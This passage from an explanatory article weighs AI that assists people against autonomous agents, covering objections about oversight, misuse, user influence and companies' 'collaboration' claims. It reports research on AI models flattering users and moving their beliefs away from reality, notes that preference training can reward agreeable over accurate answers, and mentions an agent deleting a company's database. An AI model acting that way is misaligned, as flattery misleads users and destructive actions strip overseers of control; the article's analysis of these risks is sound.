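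Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a fluent one can create false confidence. A third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on human preferences can reward agreeable answers over accurate ones. If AI became reliable enough, the argument for supervising every action would be much weaker, but people would still need an independent way to verify its reliability.

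### An assistant can also do harm

Keeping a person in charge doesn't prevent harm when that person intends it. A chatbot that can't send email can still write a convincing scam for a user to send. The user sets the goal, takes the final step and judges the result, so this is augmentation by all three tests. Limits on autonomy protect people from an AI's mistakes and misbehaviour, but preventing misuse requires other measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

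An assistant can also influence the person it advises. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others, which found that some real conversations with Claude moved users' beliefs, values or actions further from reality. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably. Other research they cite found that AI models validate people more often than humans do, and that people put more trust in the more flattering models.

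Karnofsky's proposal relies for safety on the user being free to reject the advice. That freedom protects the user less if the advice has already changed what they want, which is a serious problem for the proposal. Still, advice usually takes longer than direct action to cause harm, and a friend or colleague may notice in the meantime, whereas nobody has that chance when an agent deletes a company's database.

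### Companies that promise collaboration

Several companies say they are building AI to work with people rather than replace them, but their products are more like agents than their statements suggest.

Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started in 2025, said at its launch that it wanted to build systems that "work with people collaboratively" instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets researchers and developers adapt existing AI models to their own purposes while the company manages the computers. This gives them more control over how a model behaves, but they could use it to train either a writing assistant or an agent that replaces writers.

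The start-up humans&, whose founders include former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $480 million. It said AI should strengthen organisations and communities, and it planned software to help groups work together. This differs from giving each person an agent, because the goal belongs to a group whose members may disagree. The company had no product when it announced the funding.

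Microsoft AI, the division that makes the company's consumer Copilot, has set out the most explicit limits. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), its head, Mustafa Suleyman, rejected an unbounded AI with a high degree of autonomy and proposed very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, that would stay under human control. But Microsoft had already announced in April 2025 that Copilot could book tickets or restaurants on the web through a feature called Actions, and it also sells an autonomous coding agent through GitHub. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee that a doctor makes the decisions either, because an AI that only works on medicine could still be highly autonomous within medicine.

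Companies that sell agents make similar promises. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it told users, "You remain in control of how ChatGPT works with you", according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. Users can choose what it may access and when it needs approval, so they could have it ask about almost everything or let it run on its own. Whether it works as an assistant or an agent therefore depends partly on the default settings and on how many people change them.
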